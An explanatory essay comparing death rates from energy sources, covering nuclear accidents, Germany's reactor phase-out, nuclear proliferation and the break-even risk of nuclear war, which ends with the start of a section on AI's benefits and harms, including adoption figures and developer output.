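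A single disaster can dominate an energy source's average death rate. The failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed about 171,000 people. Without it, hydropower's rate would be 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour.

Our World in Data calculates nuclear power's death rate by dividing the deaths it counts from the Chernobyl accident (433) and Fukushima (2,314) by the 96,876 TWh that reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. Both death tolls are disputed, but nuclear power would have had to kill about 270,000 people over that period to be as deadly per TWh as gas, and about 2.4 million to be as deadly as coal.

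### Chernobyl and the linear no-threshold model

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing a reactor whose design made it unstable at low power. The power surged, explosions destroyed the reactor, and a fire spread radioactive material across Europe for about ten days. The reactor lacked the thick containment building that Western reactors of the time had to hold such material in.

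The United Nations' radiation committee conclusively attributed 43 deaths to radiation from the accident as of 2006. Twenty-eight were plant staff and emergency workers. The other 15 were among about 6,000 people diagnosed with thyroid cancer, many of whom had drunk contaminated milk as children. Most of the deaths in Our World in Data's total of 433 are additional deaths in the general population.

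Any other cancers are impossible to see in the statistics, because so many Europeans die of cancer anyway. Researchers therefore calculate them, usually with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds a proportional risk, however small the dose. If person $i$ receives a dose $D_i$, measured in sieverts, the expected number of extra deaths is

$$k\,(D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n)$$

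where $k$ is about 0.05 per sievert. The evidence for $k$ comes mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, whose cancer rates rise clearly at doses above about 0.1 sieverts. The model extends the same straight line down to zero.

When many people each receive a tiny dose, the estimated death toll depends heavily on whether such doses cause cancer. Outside the three worst-affected countries, the average European received about 0.0003 sieverts from Chernobyl over 20 years, as much as people get from natural sources in six or seven weeks. On the linear model, that adds 1.5 in 100,000 to each person's risk of dying of cancer. Across 500 million people, that comes to 7,500 deaths, or none if doses that small are harmless.

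Projections of Chernobyl's death toll therefore vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace projected 93,000. Even Greenpeace's figure would raise nuclear power's death rate only to about 1 per TWh, roughly a third of the rate for gas.

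It would also be inconsistent to dismiss these deaths merely because researchers calculated them, since nearly all the deaths attributed to coal smoke are calculated from a risk curve too. However, the curve for smoke rests on much more evidence at the levels people breathe.

Supporters of the linear model point out that damage to a single cell can start a cancer. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues found that cancer deaths among about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States rose with the dose, even at fairly low doses. Critics reply that cells can repair damage when radiation arrives slowly, and some of them have found no extra cancer in places with high natural radiation. At the doses most Europeans received from Chernobyl, any effect is too small to detect.

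The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the linear model and requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. It rejected three petitions to abandon the model in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the model and the requirement, and to issue final rules by November 2026. The Department of Energy dropped the requirement for its own sites in January 2026. Supporters of the change expect it to make reactors cheaper. Opponents say the evidence for the change is no stronger than before, and cite a 2006 review by the US National Academies that endorsed the linear model.

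### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 killed almost 20,000 people. The tsunami flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, so the cooling pumps stopped and three reactor cores melted. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted for the first time that radiation had killed a worker there. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson used the linear model to project about 130 cancer deaths worldwide from the accident, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

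The evacuation was much deadlier. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and over 50 hospital patients died during the move or soon afterwards, some after hours on buses without medical care. Our World in Data's figure of 2,314 comes from the government's count of people who died indirectly from the disaster, through exhaustion, interrupted treatment or suicide. Most were elderly. The count covers the whole prefecture, including some people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, so it probably overstates the number of deaths caused by the reactor accident.

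Some of these deaths may have been avoidable. In 2017 Ian Waddington and colleagues compared the cost of permanently relocating people with the life expectancy it saved, and found it hard to justify relocating anyone. But officials did not know on the first night how much radiation would escape, so a short evacuation of the nearest towns may have been a reasonable decision. It still turned out badly, especially for patients who would have been safer moving later or sheltering where they were.

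### How many deaths have reactors prevented?

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated what would have happened if fossil fuels had supplied all the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009. They looked at 441 reactors and assumed that coal would have replaced those that produced more than 65 per cent of their maximum output, since coal-fired stations also tend to run most of the time. They assumed gas would have replaced the rest. Worldwide, coal made up about 95 per cent of the replacement.

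They used Markandya and Wilkinson's death rates, taking 28.67 deaths per TWh for coal (the average for hard and brown coal), 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. Each TWh from a reactor therefore prevented about

$$0.95 \times 28.67 + 0.05 \times 2.82 - 0.074 \approx 27.3$$

deaths. Reactors produced about 66,000 TWh over the period, which gives 1.8 million. Kharecha and Hansen worked country by country, with a higher rate for Chinese coal, and got 1.84 million. They calculated that nuclear power had itself caused about 4,900 deaths, and thought even this might be far too high, because the rate they used depends on the linear no-threshold model.

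The death rate for coal could be as low as a quarter of the central figure or as high as four times it, so nuclear power could have prevented anywhere from about 460,000 to 7.4 million deaths. The calculation also uses the same death rates for every year. Coal-fired stations in the 1970s were dirtier than the ones Markandya and Wilkinson described, which suggests that the central estimate is too low for the early years.

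The estimate depends even more on which fuel countries would have used instead of nuclear power. If they had built gas-fired stations in place of every reactor, the same method would give only about 180,000 deaths prevented. Kharecha and Hansen reply that most reactors date from before 1990, when efficient gas-fired stations were not yet available. The estimate also leaves out oil, which France and Japan built many of their reactors to replace, but oil is nearly as deadly as coal.

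Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected in 2013 that governments could have spent money on energy efficiency and renewable power instead of reactors. This objection is weak against the historical estimate, since wind and solar were expensive and supplied little power when most reactors were built. It is stronger against Kharecha and Hansen's projection that reactors would prevent between 420,000 and 7 million further deaths by 2050. They call this range an upper limit because they assume that fossil fuels would replace every cancelled reactor.

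Even compared with gas, nuclear power prevented about 37 deaths for each one it caused. Civilian reactors are therefore strongly net-positive overall, although nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many lives they have saved.

### What happened when Germany closed its reactors

After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and decided to shut the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses the closures to estimate what replaces nuclear power in practice. Its machine-learning model, trained on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power stations, predicts how much each power station would have produced between 2011 and 2017 with and without the closures.

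The closures removed an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 TWh, imports 10.2 TWh, gas 8.3 TWh, and brown coal most of the rest. Using reported emissions, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. That is about 21 deaths for each TWh of lost nuclear power, not far below Kharecha and Hansen's estimate of 27.

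*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022) puts the cost of the phase-out at 3 to 8 billion euros a year. An earlier version, from before peer review, put it at about 12 billion dollars a year, including 8.7 billion for early deaths and 1.8 billion for climate damage. A second method in that version, based on readings from pollution monitors near the power stations, roughly halved the cost of early deaths.

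When the German government decided to close the reactors, it also raised its target for renewable power, so extra wind and solar farms might have replaced part of the lost electricity. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after allowing for this, and that the effect lasted until at least 2019.

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group, attributes 24,000 early deaths to the whole phase-out. The true figure is probably lower, because WePlanet assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that gas and imports replaced large shares of it.

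The closures also removed some risk of an accident. Reactors around the world have run for a combined 20,000 years, roughly, with two major disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by 2017 would have had about one chance in 1,000 of causing such a disaster each year. The lowest estimate of what the closures cost is 3 billion euros a year, and a disaster would have to cost about 3 trillion euros for the avoided risk to be worth that much. The Japanese government expects Fukushima to cost less than a tenth of that 3 trillion.

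### Did the opponents of nuclear power do more harm than good?

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that activists of the 1970s and 1980s drove up the cost of nuclear power, forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels, and so "created the conditions for the climate catastrophe of today". Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, agrees about nuclear power but does not accept the point as an argument for developing AI.

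The German evidence supports part of this claim. Campaigners helped bring about the closures, power companies burned more coal, and people died as a result. But protest explains less of what happened elsewhere. American power companies began cancelling orders in 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that stricter safety rules explained only part of the rise in American construction costs. Reactors also became more expensive in France, where protesters had much less influence.

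Aaronson's claim is stronger for air pollution than for climate change. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that reactors prevented 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 1971 and 2009, while fossil fuels released about 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Twice as many reactors, replacing the same mix of fuels, might have saved another 1.8 million lives, but avoiding another 64 billion tonnes would have lowered today's temperature by only about 0.03 degrees. In a much bolder estimate from 2017, Peter Lang assumed that nuclear power had kept growing as fast as in its early years, and calculated that it could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.08 degrees of warming. Most emissions come from cars, factories, heating and other sources that reactors could not easily have replaced at the time.

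Whether the activists should have known better is a separate question. One reader of Aaronson's essay pointed out that many people in the 1970s expected fossil fuels to run out soon anyway. But doctors already knew that coal smoke killed people, and in 1976 the engineer Petr Beckmann published *The Health Hazards of Not Going Nuclear*. The activists also had reasons that a count of deaths from power stations leaves out, including fear of nuclear weapons.

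Solar and wind power kill about as few people per TWh as nuclear reactors do, so blocking a reactor and getting the same amount of electricity from a wind farm causes almost no extra deaths, provided the wind farm would not have been built otherwise. If it would have been built anyway, it could have replaced coal while the reactor kept running. Closing a working reactor therefore usually causes extra deaths as long as the grid still burns coal or gas, though opposing a new one may not if the money goes to renewable power instead.

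### How bad could the next accident be?

Two disasters are too few to give a reliable average. Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French advocacy group, lists 2,394 severe coal accidents outside the developed countries of the OECD, with 38,672 deaths, and a single nuclear accident with 31. Its nuclear figure counts only people who died within two months of the accident, so the comparison leaves out deaths from cancer. It is also of little use for judging the risk of an accident worse than any so far.

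In 2016 Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette tried to estimate this tail from the cost of about 170 smaller accidents and the two large ones. They found that accidents had become rarer since the 1970s, but that the distribution of costs had a very fat tail. The chance of an accident costing more than $c$ fell roughly in proportion to

$$c^{-0.55}$$

An accident ten times as costly is then about 28 per cent as likely. Each tenfold increase in accident size therefore adds nearly three times as much to the expected cost as the previous one, so the expected cost is infinite unless something limits the damage. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents combined. Wheatley and his colleagues estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, if safety had not improved since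 2011.

Nuclear engineers object that estimating risk from past accidents treats very different reactors as one group. Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous, and operators have added flood barriers and portable generators since Fukushima. Estimates of an accident's cost are also doubtful, because they depend on both the damage and the government's response. Engineers prefer to work out how each part of a particular reactor might fail, which typically gives a less than one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per year. But five reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Calculations of how pumps and valves might fail are unreliable if they underestimate how high a tsunami could be, as Fukushima's designers did.

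Even Wheatley and his colleagues' results do not clearly justify rejecting nuclear power. They found that if no accident could cost more than Chernobyl or Fukushima, the expected annual cost of accidents would be comparable to the price of a new power station. At 10 to 20 billion dollars a year, accidents would add about 4 to 7 dollars to the cost of each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity. By comparison, the carbon dioxide from a megawatt-hour of coal power does about 200 dollars of damage, by the US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate.

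The death toll of a worst-case nuclear accident is also uncertain. A 1982 American government study estimated about 100,000 early deaths for one power station in New Jersey, while regulators who studied two other stations in 2012 expected almost none. One accident that killed 100,000 people would raise nuclear power's historical death rate to about 1.1 per TWh, still less than half the rate for gas. An accident of that size would not threaten human survival.

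### Reactors in war zones

Historical accident rates include no major radioactive release caused by an attack on a working nuclear power station. In March 2022, Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear power station, Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine. Its six reactors stopped producing electricity that September. By early 2026 the station had lost all outside power at least ten times. One outage in autumn 2025 lasted about a month, and diesel generators had to run the cooling pumps.

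Radioactive material keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, which is why Fukushima's reactors melted after they had stopped. This heat fades with time, so after more than three years without operating, Zaporizhzhia's reactors would take much longer to overheat than Fukushima's did, giving engineers more time to restore cooling. The radioactive iodine in Zaporizhzhia's reactors, the substance that caused thyroid cancer after Chernobyl, has also decayed. An attack on one of Ukraine's nine working reactors could be much more dangerous.

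Zaporizhzhia has not yet caused a large release of radiation, but that is limited evidence from a single war. A planner who expects a reactor to run for 60 or 80 years has to consider whether the country will stay at peace that long. Solar panels and wind turbines do not carry this risk, though dams do, as the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in June 2023 showed.

### Waste and the cost of construction

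Used fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, but it is solid and takes up little space, and no member of the public is known to have died of radiation from stored fuel at a civilian power station. Finland has built a deep repository in rock that has barely moved for over a billion years. In most countries, agreeing on a site has been the harder problem. A 2024 study for the German government's waste regulator found that Germany might not choose one until the 2070s. *Delays and Deferrals in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2024) examines the risk that such delays will leave Germany's waste fund short of money. Leaks from a repository would probably be slow and local, so waste is a weaker reason to prefer coal than many people assume.

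The strongest objection to new reactors is their price. Two reactors finished in the US state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and were seven years late. Flamanville 3 in France began supplying electricity in December 2024, 12 years late and at about four times its original budget. China and South Korea have built reactors faster and much more cheaply, which suggests high costs are not inevitable.

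Nuclear power's high price also leads to more deaths if the same money could have replaced more coal. In 2025 the investment bank Lazard estimated that a megawatt-hour from a new American reactor costs about 180 dollars, while one from a large solar farm costs about 60. At those prices, a billion dollars would buy about 5.6 TWh of nuclear electricity or 16.7 TWh of solar. If each replaced coal at 24.6 deaths per TWh, the reactor would save about 140 lives and the solar farm about 410. Solar's advantage shrinks as a grid adds more of it, because extra panels produce most when electricity is already plentiful. Batteries can store some of that electricity for the evening, but few can yet cover a dark, windless week in January, when a reactor is most useful.

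Early in 2026, companies were building roughly 70 reactors worldwide, about half of them in China. Nuclear power supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, down from 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, the month Belgium's parliament repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power. Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest nuclear power station, in January 2026. The American government wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. If they take as long to build as the two in Georgia did, they will not start running until the 2040s. How many lives they save will depend on how much coal and gas American power companies are still burning by then.

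## Does the link to nuclear weapons change the verdict on nuclear power?

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear reactors prevented about 1.84 million deaths by replacing coal and gas, but their count leaves out the risk of nuclear war. If civilian nuclear power has raised the chance of such a war even slightly, the expected deaths could exceed that number. Power reactors seem to have done little to spread nuclear weapons, but the evidence is too thin to rule out an effect large enough to outweigh the lives saved.

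### How reactor fuel and bomb material overlap

A fission bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which easily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb makers want about 90 per cent. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, describes how centrifuges raise the proportion. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast, so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. They repeat this in one machine after another.

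The same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material, and making fuel takes most of the work of making bomb material. If a plant started with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and removed only uranium-238, taking away 825 atoms would leave a mixture with 4 per cent uranium-235. Removing another 163 would bring it to 60 per cent, and four more would bring it to 90 per cent. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, but the pattern is similar.

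Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the highly radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. France does this to make new reactor fuel, but separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb. Light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, usually run on the same fuel for years, which produces a mixture of plutonium isotopes that is less convenient for weapons but still usable. Fuhrmann says that states seeking plutonium are more likely to use a research reactor, or a power reactor with heavy water or graphite, because these can run on natural uranium.

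A country that imports fuel for a light-water reactor and returns the spent fuel gains trained engineers but no bomb material. If it has its own enrichment or reprocessing plant, however, it has overcome one of the main obstacles to building a bomb.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check that countries do not divert nuclear material. They compare records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of enriched uranium. They aim to notice if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing, which they define as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is nearly ready to use in a bomb, they try to notice within about a month.

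Inspectors can count fuel rods at a power station fairly easily, but measuring plutonium dissolved in acid is much harder. At its design capacity, Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras and frequent checks. Inspectors can easily miss a secret plant, as they did in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. They also can't stop a country from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

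### Does civilian nuclear power spread weapons?

Fuhrmann used a list of more than 2,000 agreements in which countries promised each other nuclear technology, materials or training for peaceful purposes. He then compared how soon countries with more agreements started weapons programmes between 1950 and 2000, allowing for wealth, industry, military disputes and other factors. In his main model, the yearly chance that a country with $N$ agreements starts a programme is proportional to

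$$e^{0.106N}$$

so each extra agreement raises it by about 11 per cent. Each agreement also raised the chance of acquiring a bomb by 8 or 12 per cent, depending on which list of weapons programmes he used. Having a long-standing military rival mattered far more, multiplying the chance of starting a programme almost tenfold.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) concludes that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread, especially to countries that face security threats. Fuhrmann thinks such help creates both skills and officials with an interest in using them.

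However, the number of agreements is a crude measure of help. Luxembourg, which has never had a power reactor, received 63 of them, while India received 39. A government already interested in a bomb may also sign more agreements because of that interest. Fuhrmann drops countries from the analysis once they start a weapons programme, but this does not correct for interest that began earlier. His dissertation also found that states seeking nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian help.

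In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022, first published in 2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller looked only at power reactors, using yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, compared with 0.25 per cent for the others. When he also counted reactors under construction, the result reversed, to 0.51 per cent with a reactor and 0.20 per cent without. These percentages depend on very few cases, as the 0.51 per cent represents four weapons programmes and the 0.17 per cent only one.

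Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. After allowing for this, Miller found that having a reactor built or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, while having an industrial economy multiplied them by about 7. The effect of reactors was not statistically significant in any of his nine main models, and it was slightly negative in seven. But he acknowledges that with so few weapons programmes, the data could miss a real effect.

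Nuclear energy programmes do not seem to have helped countries finish a bomb either. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that had such a programme while seeking nuclear weapons have acquired them, compared with three of the eight that had none.

One of Miller's two explanations is that an energy programme attracts attention. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb. Analysts underestimated progress in 52 per cent of their assessments of countries without an energy programme, but in only 15 per cent of those with one. However, they overestimated progress in 48 per cent of their assessments of countries with a programme, so they were not much more accurate about those countries overall. The United States also imposed sanctions on countries with a programme more than three times as often as on those without.

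His other explanation is that sanctions hurt more when a country depends on imported fuel and reactor parts. At the time, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. This pressure may weaken. Russia now exports more reactors than the United States does, and *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a report from the American think tank CNAS, predicts that sanctions will lose force as countries find ways around them.

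The two studies can both be right, because more than 20 of the countries with agreements on nuclear power never began building a power reactor. Miller's method compares countries that have reactors with countries that do not, so it misses the harm done when one country's fuel industry helps other countries seek weapons. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company that worked for Urenco, a European supplier of reactor fuel. He used them to help build Pakistan's bomb, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

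### India, South Korea and Iran

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a Canadian-supplied research reactor, using heavy water from the United States. American training had also helped Indian engineers with reprocessing. Fuhrmann stresses that all this help was meant for peaceful purposes. But the plutonium did not come from a power station, and nuclear electricity mattered mainly because it gave India a civilian reason to build a reprocessing plant.

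South Korea began seeking a bomb around 1970 and started building its first power reactor soon afterwards. When it tried to buy a reprocessing plant, the United States threatened to cut off its nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened not to sell it reactors. South Korea badly needed electricity that did not depend on oil, and it gave up the weapons programme in the late 1970s. Miller thinks it did so partly because it wanted reactors, and also because the United States threatened to withdraw military protection. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process towards South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use, which could make similar pressure harder to apply.

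Iran is a less reassuring case. The United States supplied its first research reactor in the 1960s. According to a guest post published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Iranian scientists used fuel from that reactor in secret reprocessing experiments between 1988 and 1992. Iran later built enrichment plants, saying it needed them to make reactor fuel. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that by June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, far above what a power station needs. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

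Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports more strikes in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. The United States and Iran then signed an interim agreement, and in June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). By November inspectors had still not returned to the enrichment sites. Grossi said the agency did not know where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي*). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would have to wait until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met.

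Inspectors have never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). The only Iranian site they can still inspect is the Bushehr power station, which poses little proliferation risk because Russia supplies its fuel and takes it back after use.

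Iran's enrichment attracted the scrutiny and sanctions that Miller describes, and nobody has shown that Iran has built a bomb. But trying to stop a country from getting a bomb can also kill people. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten earlier military strikes on nuclear programmes. Many of the targets were officially peaceful and under international inspection.

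### The break-even risk

Kharecha and Hansen's 1.84 million prevented deaths cover 39 years, or about 47,000 a year. If a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, the rise in its yearly probability that would cancel this benefit is

$$\Delta p^* = \frac{47{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{21{,}000}$$

Their wider range of 460,000 to 7.4 million prevented deaths puts the break-even rise between 1 in 85,000 and 1 in 5,300. If gas rather than coal had replaced every reactor, the break-even rise would be only about 1 in 220,000.

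Counting deaths rather than years of life lost also favours reactors, because coal smoke mostly kills older people while a nuclear war would kill people of all ages. If someone killed by smoke typically loses ten years of life and someone killed in the war typically loses 40, the break-even rise falls from 1 in 21,000 to about 1 in 85,000. Counting future generations would lower it further if the war had any chance of causing extinction.

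### How likely is a nuclear war?

Baum cites a risk analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at about 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated one part of that risk, a full-scale war starting from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. One such crisis in 50 years suggests a rate of 2 per cent a year. He assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the three figures gives an annual risk of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent.

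In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8 per cent. That is about 0.05 and 0.1 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. These estimates are more useful here than Baum's range because they refer to a war that would kill at least 800 million people, while his range could include much smaller wars. All these figures are largely guesses, since the only nuclear attacks in war so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, happened when only one country had the bomb.

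### How many people would it kill?

Nuclear winter is the greatest source of uncertainty about how many people a nuclear war would kill. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Baum writes that the resulting famine could threaten millions or even billions of people.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly and that more than 5 billion could then starve. After a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, they estimated, more than 2 billion could starve. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, and people might adapt better than this assumes.

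Other scientists doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. Alan Robock, who had worked with Xia, objected that the simulated area had too little to burn. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the effect on the climate depended heavily on how much fuel each part of a city contained. The historical evidence is mixed too, since a firestorm developed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

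The table shows what share of the yearly risk of war would have to come from civilian nuclear power to cancel its benefit.

| Yearly chance of war | 360 million deaths | 1 billion deaths | 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 26% | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

### How much of the risk comes from civilian power?

Nobody has measured this share, and it affects the verdict as much as the chance of war or the number of deaths does. Miller's figures allow a rough estimate. If energy programmes multiply the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, about one of the four weapons programmes he counted in countries with reactors would not otherwise have begun. Four of the nine countries that sought a bomb alongside an energy programme succeeded, so this implies about half an extra nuclear-armed state. If each of today's nine nuclear-armed states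 added equally to the risk of war, half a state would account for about 6 per cent of it.

That is enough to cancel the benefit if the chance of a war that kills 1 billion people is 0.1 per cent a year, but not if it is 0.05 per cent. The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because the United States and Russia own most of the world's warheads and neither got its bomb from a power programme. It may be too low in another, because it leaves out Khan's stolen designs. The figure of 1.4 is also statistically compatible with no effect. A weapon that spread because of a reactor could remain a danger long after the reactor closed.

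### Why giving up reactors would not remove the bomb

Nuclear weapons came before nuclear electricity. The United States used its first bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid in 1954. Israel and North Korea later built bombs without a working nuclear power station. Miller points out that a small centrifuge plant is easier to hide without an energy programme to draw attention to it. In 1983 American intelligence analysts thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s, but Iraq turned to secret enrichment instead.

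Reactors have also used up bomb material. Under a 1993 agreement known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. For much of the next two decades, this fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Russia could have diluted the uranium without reactors to burn it, but it would have had no customer to pay for the work. The programme left less material for anyone to steal or turn back into weapons, though Russia kept thousands of warheads.

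Nuclear weapons may also have saved lives by deterring conventional war. The great powers have not fought one another on the scale of the Second World War since 1945. If nuclear weapons prevented one war that would have killed 80 million people, they have saved an average of about a million lives a year since then. That would offset the expected deaths from a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills 1 billion.

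Deterrence may not explain the absence of another world war, since alliances, trade and memories of the last one also discouraged it. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before statistics could distinguish it from luck. Nuclear weapons did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting in 1999 or 2025, although they may have kept those conflicts small. Even if deterrence works, its benefits count in favor of civilian nuclear power only for the share of weapons that civilian power helped to spread. If that share is very small, civilian power is responsible for few of the lives saved by deterrence and few of the expected deaths from nuclear war.

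### Which new reactors are worth the risk?

A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal, it saves about 220 lives a year, as estimated with Kharecha and Hansen's method. That benefit would justify an increase of at most about 1 in 4.6 million in the yearly chance of a war that kills 1 billion people. If the reactor replaces solar power, it saves almost nobody, so even a smaller increase would be too much.

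Another reactor in China, which has had the bomb since 1964, probably adds less than this. Germany had no nuclear weapons, but its reactors had run under inspection for decades, so closing them probably did little to prevent a war. The risk is harder to dismiss when a country with a dangerous rival builds an enrichment plant along with its first reactor. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. Miller thinks the United States should not demand this promise from every customer, because some would buy from Russia instead and the United States would lose its influence over them.

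## What good and harm has AI done so far?

AI has probably done more good than harm so far, though fossil fuels have done far more of both. Most of the evidence is about ordinary benefits and harms, such as faster programming and fewer jobs for beginners. A smaller amount, from a laboratory trial, security tests and one serious incident, is relevant to whether more capable systems could cause a catastrophe.

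### How widely people use it

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Use at work has also grown quickly. Employ America, a research group, notes that 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that by mid-2025, 46 per cent of respondents in an American survey used language models at work. The 2023 figure is a share of firms and the 2025 figure is a share of respondents, so use grew less than the two numbers suggest.

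Many people pay nothing for AI, so sales figures leave out much of what they gain. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was about $98, from which they estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid. The estimate is rough and covers only what users think they gain, so it would include the value a student places on a chatbot that writes his essays, even if he learns less by using it.

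### More code than software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, and their output is easy to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their productivity within a year. The company counted pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

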